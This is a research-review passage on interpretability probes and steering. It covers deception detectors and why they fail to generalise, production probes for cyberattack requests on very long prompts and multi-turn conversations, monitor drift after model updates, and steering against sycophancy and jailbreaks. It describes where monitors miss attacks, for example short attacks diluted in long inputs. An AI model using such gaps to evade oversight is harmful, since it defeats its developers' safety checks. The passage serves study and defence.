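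It can also be hard to establish that a model is lying. One earlier model, which another group trained to secretly believe that the user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time. If a model doesn't hold the belief it denies, it isn't lying, and a probe that doesn't flag it is correct. Cooney and colleagues therefore checked for the belief in each model's written reasoning, which gives an advantage to any detector that reads the reasoning. A language model that read it scored 0.82.

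Deception probes transfer poorly even between existing datasets. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post, reports results from five models for probes that were each trained on one of three datasets. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their own dataset, but 0.468 on the other two, slightly worse than guessing.

More flexible detectors have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models, not probes, to report whether they had lied. The models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay.

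### What a false-positive rate of 1% means

Because harmful requests are rare, a probe that flags only 1% of harmless requests can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches every harmful request but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are not. The probe raises 100 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

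In general, if a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and the probe flags a share $r$ of the harmful ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, $r = 1$ and $f = 0.01$, this is 0.0099. The probe already catches everything, so only a lower $f$ can raise this value. For half of the alarms to be correct, $f$ would have to be about 0.0001, a hundred times lower.

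A probe with a 1% false-positive rate can still be useful if a second classifier checks the requests it flags. In the example, a slower and more accurate classifier would have to check about 10,000 requests instead of a million. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, about 100 would remain, alongside up to 100 correct flags. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both could wrongly flag a harmless question about computer viruses.

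### Long prompts and conversations

Google DeepMind ran into these problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes this work, which informed probes that Google has since deployed. The team trained most of its probes without long prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them code. Some of these prompts contained a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

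A probe that averages its scores over tokens will almost certainly miss a short attack in a long input. If a 90-token attack scores 10 on every token and the other 899,910 tokens score 0, the average is 0.001. Attention probes have the same problem. Even if each attack token gets a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one, the attack gets only about 9% of the total weight.

The opposite approach uses only the highest-scoring token. The paper calls this MultiMax when each of several heads picks its own token. This removes the dilution, but one of the many harmless tokens in a very long prompt may score highly by accident. The team selected a compromise design for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. A short attack can fill a window, while a single odd token has less effect.

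| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Multi-turn attacks missed (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
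| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Conversations are also difficult because an attacker can begin with innocent questions and reveal their purpose only over several turns, and a legitimate conversation about security may begin the same way. Although the training data included both kinds of conversation, the selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks. A linear probe that used the peak of a moving average missed 5% of the attacks but flagged 75% of the legitimate conversations.

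The last column combines nine error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. By this measure Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the requests, was slightly more accurate than the best probes. But a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, and the paper estimates that running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% or so to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the exact order of these methods is doubtful. None of the probe designs is safe against people who try to evade it.

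### New styles, subjects and datasets

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the style, the subject and how the questions were written have usually changed at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed them separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether the answer to a medical exam question was correct. The average AUROC was 0.775 on new questions in the original textbook style.

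Rewriting the questions as patients' questions, clinical notes or internet slang lowered the probes' scores by 0.095 on average, and clinical notes were the hardest for every model. Scores fell by only 0.031 on medical specialties that weren't in the training data. They fell more on other exam collections, by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian entrance exams. On MedMCQA the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, barely better than guessing.

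When Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training exam, the AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 before, so the format wasn't responsible. By elimination, they suspect the way the examiners wrote the wrong answers, but they didn't test this directly. Training on all four styles recovered 0.061 of the loss from changes of style, so variety in the training data helps to some extent. Negation was again a problem. The probes' most confident mistakes included rejecting correct statements that contained an explicit negation.

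*Latent Undertow* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a larger scale, with probes trained on 28 datasets at a time and tested on a 29th. Accuracy varied far more with the choice of test dataset than with the design of the probe. Its standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 when training and test examples came from the same datasets. An ordinary random split into training and test data would therefore have hidden nearly all of this variation.

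What goes wrong inside the model? Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. Their score measures how much the remaining answers improve as one discards those the probe trusts least, with 0 for random discarding and 1 for perfect. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data. Trained on a mixture of other datasets it scored 0.46, and trained on a single dataset for a different task it scored 0.32. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. So on short answers, most of the probes were worse than no probe at all once the data changed. (On long answers this probability was useless, and the same probe fell from 0.32 to 0.04.)

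Linear probes trained and tested within each of these datasets still worked, so the activations contained the information. But a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers on one dataset didn't separate them on another. Some design choices also mattered more after a shift. A probe on the last layer was a little worse than one on a middle layer on familiar data (0.54 against 0.63), but much worse on the mildest shift (0.26 against 0.46).

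A lower score on new data can also mean that the data contain less information about what the probe predicts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a small prediction task in which a probe explained 64% of the variation in one quantity before a shift and 40% after it. The raw scores couldn't show whether the representation had got worse or the quantity had become harder to infer. Training a second probe on the new data, as Stacey and colleagues did, gives an idea of how high a probe can still score.

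### New versions of a model

Developers replace their models often, and training a new probe each time means collecting activations again and perhaps labels too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether old probes for harmful requests can be reused. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, using 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The probes were then applied, unchanged, to two successors of each base model: a chat model and a *distilled* model, which was trained on text written by a stronger model.

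On prompts of the same kind, the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, which is surprising because the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions, a 30-degree rotation should leave $\cos 30° \approx 87\%$ of the separation between the classes. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of what a new probe could achieve. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the score.

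The probes were worse at recognising harm than these numbers suggest. In a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, they flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Thresholds also didn't carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% in the second.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, got less encouraging results for some other probes. Probes lost 0.05 AUROC or more in only 1.9% of cases after *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, but in 43% to 54% of cases after *fine-tuning*, which means further training on new data. Averaged over all the updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost this much, compared with only 8% of those for refusal. The refusal probes used the same collection of prompts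 as Tsatsos's, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The information survived here too, and newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance. Another repair needs no labels: it runs texts through the old and new models and learns to map the new activations onto the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this method recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

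But a monitor can become unusable even if its AUROC stays the same. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmless requests cross the threshold. Shire and Kim measured this on 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless requests flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 per million to over 150,000. In every case where the share at least doubled or halved, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. The fix is to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them again after each update and move the threshold until it flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels, but it can't repair a probe that has lost its ability to rank.

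### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A probe can't normally move between models that were trained separately, because their activations may differ in size and their axes have nothing in common. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and compute its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor $a_i$:

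$$R_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}.$$

With 300 anchors, every input becomes 300 angles, one per anchor, whatever the size of the model. Rotating all the activations together doesn't change these angles. If two models represent the same texts as similar, a probe trained on one model's angles should work on the other's.

Probes often still work on models they weren't trained on. A probe that predicts from the first 128 tokens whether a model will solve a maths problem had an AUROC of 0.818 on the model it was trained on and 0.780 on others. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probe kept $0.280/0.318 \approx 88\%$ of its advantage over guessing. For the other tasks, the share kept ranged from 85%, for detecting unsafe responses, to 99%, for predicting which answer a model would choose. However, ordinary probes moved between two models with activations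 of the same size did no better than guessing.

Some transfers clearly failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred maths probe scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, transferred probes averaged 0.731, compared with 0.891 for probes trained on the same model they were tested on. Most of that gap came from one small model that answered the questions badly. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the losses were larger than the AUROC scores suggest, which matters if the probe is used as a monitor.

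### Can anyone predict which shifts a probe will survive?

Probes don't work reliably on new data and new models, and several obvious ways to predict when they will work have failed. Mishra and colleagues tried their probes on questions that patients had posted online, which on every surface measure differed more from the training exam than the other exams did. On the two larger models, the probes still scored 0.68 and 0.695, well above their results on MedMCQA. Tsatsos found that the angle of rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. But Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity between kinds of lie predicted transfer better than their own categories did. Perhaps similarity matters only when a detector has learned surface features rather than something more general, but telling which it has learned is the original problem.

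Duan has made the most progress on predicting which probes will fail when the model changes. A trained predictor ranked probes by how much performance they would lose, using only information available before the update. It beat the best simple rule in three of four tests on unfamiliar groups of cases, including new kinds of update. These results are good enough to decide which probes to check first, but they come from two fairly small models. Bakker and Louizos leave predicting transfer failures to future work, and suggest measuring how well the anchors cover the new data. When the data changes, checking a probe still requires labelling some of the new examples and testing the probe on them.

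## Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, as the experiments on verb tense showed. To test for use, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. They can replace an activation with one from another run, remove it, or add something to it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the *clean* input and "The Colosseum is in" as the *corrupted* one. The method takes three runs:

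1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output. It answers "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one. The later layers then run as usual.

If "Paris" becomes more likely in the last run, the replaced activation carried information about which landmark the text mentions. Repeating this for every head, layer and position shows where that information matters.

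The results of activation patching depend on the choice of inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model processes the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where it represents the language. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both inputs, however important they are. For example, if part of the model works out that the answer must be a place, swapping its activations between two landmarks changes nothing.

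### Measuring the effect

Researchers often measure the effect in *log-odds*. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) reports that patching a particular square of the board in one layer lowered the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. A fall of 1.88 divides the odds by $e^{1.88} \approx 6.55$. A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1, so its odds drop to 0.153 and its probability to $0.153/1.153 \approx 13\%$. The same fall takes a probability of 90% to 58%, and one of 99% only to 94%, so the size of the effect measured in probability depends heavily on the starting probability.

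With only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the difference between their logits. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this *logit difference* more than other measures, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and so, roughly, add to the logits too. Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

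If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the clean run, trails by 4 in the corrupted run and leads by 2 after patching, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A patch that merely damages the model can also raise the score, because damage tends to make all answers more equal, which narrows Rome's lead. It's therefore worth checking the two logits separately.

### Which way to patch

The procedure above, called *denoising*, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activations were necessary for it. Jenner and colleagues used noising, so their 1.88 measures how much the model loses when activations are corrupted.

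Denoising and noising can give different results. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both send it the right signal. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that A doesn't matter. Noising A reveals its role by breaking the behaviour. If C needs a signal from only one of them, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one has no effect because the other still works.

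Denoising can also give a late component too much credit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because that activation already contains the result of everything before it.

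Real models have redundancy of this kind. In the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", researchers found that disabling the heads that normally copy the name causes *backup heads* to take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a head that normally adds 1 to the logit would appear to add only 0.3. Other heads consistently lower the logit of the right answer, so removing them improves performance. An explanation that leaves those heads out can appear to account for more than 100% of the model's performance.

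### Ablation and unnatural activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a chosen alternative. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11. Later layers have only received values in that range, so setting it to zero may break them even if they ignore the difference between 9 and 11. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpreting reward models, suggests zero ablation when no contrasting input is available, but warns that it inherently puts the model in an unnatural state.

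*Mean ablation* replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which would be about 10 here. The average may be a value the component never produces. For example, a neuron that is near 0 half the time and near 10 the other half has an average of about 5. *Resample ablation*, which is the same operation as noising, avoids this problem by using the activation from another real input. Even a real value may form a combination with the run's other activations that never occurs naturally.

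Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corruption matters. An influential earlier study had corrupted its prompts by adding strong random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle feed-forward blocks. Zhang and Nanda also saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it nearly disappeared when they swapped in another real subject instead. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject.

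Noise also made a useful head in the first layer of GPT-2 small seem to hurt performance. The head helps detect that a name appears twice, but its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, which suggests that the noise had broken it. Realistic swaps avoided this error, but patching one head at a time with them still found only one of the three main heads that copy the name.

### Steering

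Patching needs a second run to copy from. Steering adds the same vector to the activations on any input:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\theta.$$

The vector $\theta$ is often the difference of means from the section on training probes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the worked example there, $\theta$ was (2, 0) and the threshold for "true" was 5. The activation (2, 4) projects to $2 \times 2 + 0 \times 4 = 4$, so the probe classes it as false. Adding half of $\theta$ gives

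$$(2, 4) + 0.5 \times (2, 0) = (3, 4),$$

which projects to 6 and crosses the threshold.

Adding a probe's direction to an activation always raises the activation's projection onto that direction, and therefore the probe's score, whatever the model does with the direction. Only a change in the model's output, not the higher score, is evidence that the model uses it. A different probe may not even change its classification. The logistic-regression probe from the same example still classifies (3, 4) as false.

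Nanda's exercise on steering a model with the difference between happy and sad prompts tests the effect by having another language model rate how happy the resulting texts are. Nanda advises leaving out each prompt's first token when averaging activations, since its activations are often abnormally large. Nanda also advises trying many strengths, because a weak push may do nothing and a strong one can turn the text into nonsense. Steering with a random vector of the same length is a good control, because it shows how much any push of that size would change the text.

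### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Persona Matters* (2026) gives examples of the instructions it uses. For apathy, one instruction calls for emotional detachment and minimal engagement, and another for the opposite. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two resulting sets of responses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines five phrasings of the instruction with 20 prompts to get 100 responses per trait, then tests the vector on 20 new, neutral prompts. A language model scores the steered responses for the trait and for coherence.

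Subtracting a vector can suppress a trait almost completely. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy and hallucination (made-up facts) in three models. Trait scores fell from 4–34% to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% in every case but one, where it fell to 40%.

They mainly studied *preventative steering*, which *adds* the vector while the model trains on data that would teach it the trait. This is meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the weights, and the researchers remove the vector afterwards. Without steering, this data raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, hallucination scores were still 70% to 95%, and sycophancy scores were 28% to 76%.

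The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on how the model handled harmful requests. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of these requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while scores for general knowledge and coherence hardly changed. This unintended effect made the model safer, perhaps by undoing damage from the training data. Steering against sycophancy slightly raised the same share in a Llama model, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

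Side effects like these are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the results on 67 behaviours. On average, a vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

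The angle between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement explained only 23%. One reason is that the effects aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle is the same in both cases, so it can't predict opposite effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector changes as it passes through later layers and then applying probes to the result. This predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the major side effects without any steering.

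### The assistant axis

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that separates the assistant from these characters. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a lawyer, a ghost or a jester, and averaged the activations for each role. The *assistant axis* is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average over the roles it fully adopted. This axis closely matches the direction along which the role averages vary most.

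Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made models more resistant to jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character.

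Models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own consciousness. The farther a model was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to answer the next question harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from that end, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

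Constant steering would also push responses that are already normal, so Lu and colleagues proposed *activation capping*. With $v$ a vector of length 1 along the axis and $\tau$ a threshold, the rule is

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0).$$

Take $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 3$. The activation (2, 4) has a projection of 2, so the rule moves it to (3, 4). The activation (4, 2) has a projection of 4, which is already above the threshold, so it stays the same. Capping activations in eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best, so results on a fresh test might be less favourable.

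The threshold doesn't carry over to other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two English runs. A threshold set in English would have altered the model's ordinary state in all 30 other languages.

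The English axis was still almost as good for steering as each language's own axis. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from the assistant end, the rate of harmful help was only 2.1 percentage points higher with each language's own axis than with the English one, so quite different vectors can evidently have similar effects.

Moving a model's activations back along the axis doesn't always restore its behaviour, either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested this on Qwen 3 32B after its persona had drifted during long coding sessions. Steering moved the activations back towards the assistant end, and stronger steering moved them further, but the judged behaviour didn't recover. The test covered one layer and a few strengths, so another setting might have worked.

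### Do directions that detect a property also control it?

Marks and Tegmark's more accurate truth probes didn't always have more effect on the model, an early sign that a direction can work well for detection but less well for control. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds more widely. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, for sycophancy, and for whether a conversation has high stakes, then steered the model with the same directions. They scaled the steering so that a strength of 1 moves the average negative example onto the average positive one.

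They measured the effect in two ways. In the *readout* test, the model reads a transcript that lacks the property and says whether the property is present. Steering changes only the activations on the transcript. A score of 0 means steering didn't change the answer, and 1 means steering shifted it all the way to the usual answer for transcripts with the property. In the other test, the model writes its own reply under steering, and another language model scores the reply from 1 to 10.

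| Property | Best detector on new data (AUROC) | Best steering direction by readout | Layer for detection | Layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression (0.722) | Difference of means | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression (0.774) | Difference of means | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | Attention probe | 19 | 6–10 |

The best detector was never the best steering direction, and for two properties the best layers for steering came well before the best layer for detection. Sycophancy reversed the usual pattern, possibly because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mostly in their final word. Averaging over all the tokens diluted that difference, while the attention probe could learn to focus on the final word. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token direction that detected sycophancy best, so it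 might have worked well for steering too.

The two tests of steering also gave different results. On new conversations, steering with the difference of means for high stakes moved the readout by 1.34 at strength 2, but the score for the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. The replies hardly changed for deception either. For sycophancy at strength 1, the readout moved *away* from sycophancy by 0.92, while the score for the replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. Coherence also fell to 4.17 out of 10, so the judge may have been scoring partly garbled text. The exact numbers are uncertain because the tests used one small model, 24 replies per setting and a judge that nobody compared with human raters. But the difference between the results is large enough to show that changing how a model classifies a text is different from changing what it writes.

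### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

A model can also give a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one in its activations. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied this with prompts that pair eight names of people or things with eight tasks. After 64 random tokens, the prompt asks for the task paired with one of the names. The pairs are new every time, so the model can't know the answer from training.

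Ravulapalli and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token's activations in 16 models and tested them on the questions each model got wrong. Two models made too few mistakes to measure. In the other 14, the probes identified the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight at random. The best result was 65%. To check that the probes weren't just detecting which tasks appeared in the prompt, the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the name in the question. The probes' answers generally changed with the name.

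They then used the probe to correct the model. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation for prompts whose answer is task $c$. If the model answers $e$ and the probe predicts $\hat c$, the edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e\rVert}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. When the probe and the model agree, the edit does nothing. The edit uses only the probe's prediction, never the correct answer.

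In a version of the task with six pairs, the edit raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32.3% to 75.2%, while Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 89.0% to 89.7%. The probe's edit corrected between 10% and 67% of the wrong answers, compared with 2% to 18% for random vectors of the same length. It also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right.

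An accurate probe doesn't always make it possible to correct a model's mistakes. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even an edit towards the known correct answer repaired only 18% of the mistakes, so the chosen layer apparently had little control over the output. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two studies in which similar edits failed to correct hallucinations and clinical errors. Their own task is artificial and has one-word answers, which may make its mistakes easier to repair.

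### What a successful intervention leaves open

If an edit towards the probe's answer makes the model give that answer, the activations at that point can influence the output, but the model may not normally produce its answer that way. Ravulapalli and colleagues' check of their own code is an extreme example. In the last block, they added the difference between the output vectors for the right and wrong answers, and this repaired at least 99% of the mistakes. The edit writes the answer almost directly into the output, so it would work however the model had arrived at its mistake.

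Steering results have the same ambiguity, because several vectors can produce the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The selected role vectors had 68% as much effect as a vector made specifically for sycophancy in one model, and 98% as much in another, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. The two kinds of vector may act on the same mechanism later in the model, or on different mechanisms. Either way, a vector that reduces sycophancy isn't necessarily the model's own representation of it.

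A failed intervention is also inconclusive. A backup component may have taken over, or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, the wrong strength or a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses. The evidence that the model normally uses the information is stronger when a change no larger than natural variation affects the output, and when removing the information from an ordinary run damages the behaviour. Researchers can test a proposed route step by step with *path patching*, which changes only what one component passes to another. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that even these results apply only to the kinds of prompt in the experiment.

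## Can activations be translated into words?

Probes and steering vectors cover only properties that a researcher has chosen in advance. Other methods turn an activation into words, so a researcher can see what it might contain without first naming a property and labelling examples of it.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest of these methods is the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally applies its output matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer $\ell$:

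$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is layer normalisation. The result is what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading "A B C A B", which it should continue with "C". The lens might first show "C" among the 20 likeliest tokens at layer 6, then show it climbing until it takes first place at the last layer.

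The lens works in late layers because each layer only adds to the stream, so by then the vector is close to its final form. It works poorly in early layers because they can store information in directions that the output matrix doesn't translate into the right words. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output matrix takes the first entry as the logit for "Paris" and the second as the logit for "Rome". After layer 4 the stream is (0, 2), and a later layer adds (2, −2), so the final vector is (2, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 88%, but the logit lens at layer 4 gives 88% to "Rome".

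The *tuned lens* learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, so it needs no labels. If the later layer in the example always swaps the two entries, the tuned lens for layer 4 learns to swap them too, and it outputs "Paris".

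*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists several findings from decoding intermediate layers in this way. Models refine their predictions gradually with depth. Multilingual models pass through something close to English before they produce another language. Wrongly answered examples in a prompt mislead the model only after a certain layer.

Matching the final output has a drawback, though. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, then that a spider has 8 legs. A tuned lens scores best in training if it reads "8" from every layer, including a layer where the model has only worked out "spider".

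### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens meant to show these intermediate steps. It measures how a small change to the stream at one layer would affect what the model goes on to write. For a small enough change the effect is roughly linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian* describes it. The *Jacobian lens* averages this matrix over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a position $t$ and an equal or later position $t'$:

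$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

In the Paris example, the later layer swaps the two entries, so

$$J_4 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_4\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the lens reads "Paris". The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. The tuned lens would find the same swap here, but by looking for whatever best predicts the output, whereas the Jacobian measures the effect of the activation itself. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also pick up words that the model isn't about to write but might write later. As *U-Space* (2026) points out, the average depends only on the model, so researchers need to compute it only once.

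On the question about legs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the stream's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the model, 42 a few layers later, and 49 only near the end.

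The lens can show a word that the model isn't using for its current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the researchers asked. When they asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap.

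The Jacobian lens reads only single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they only show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens quite useful, and better than the tuned lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

### Language models as readers

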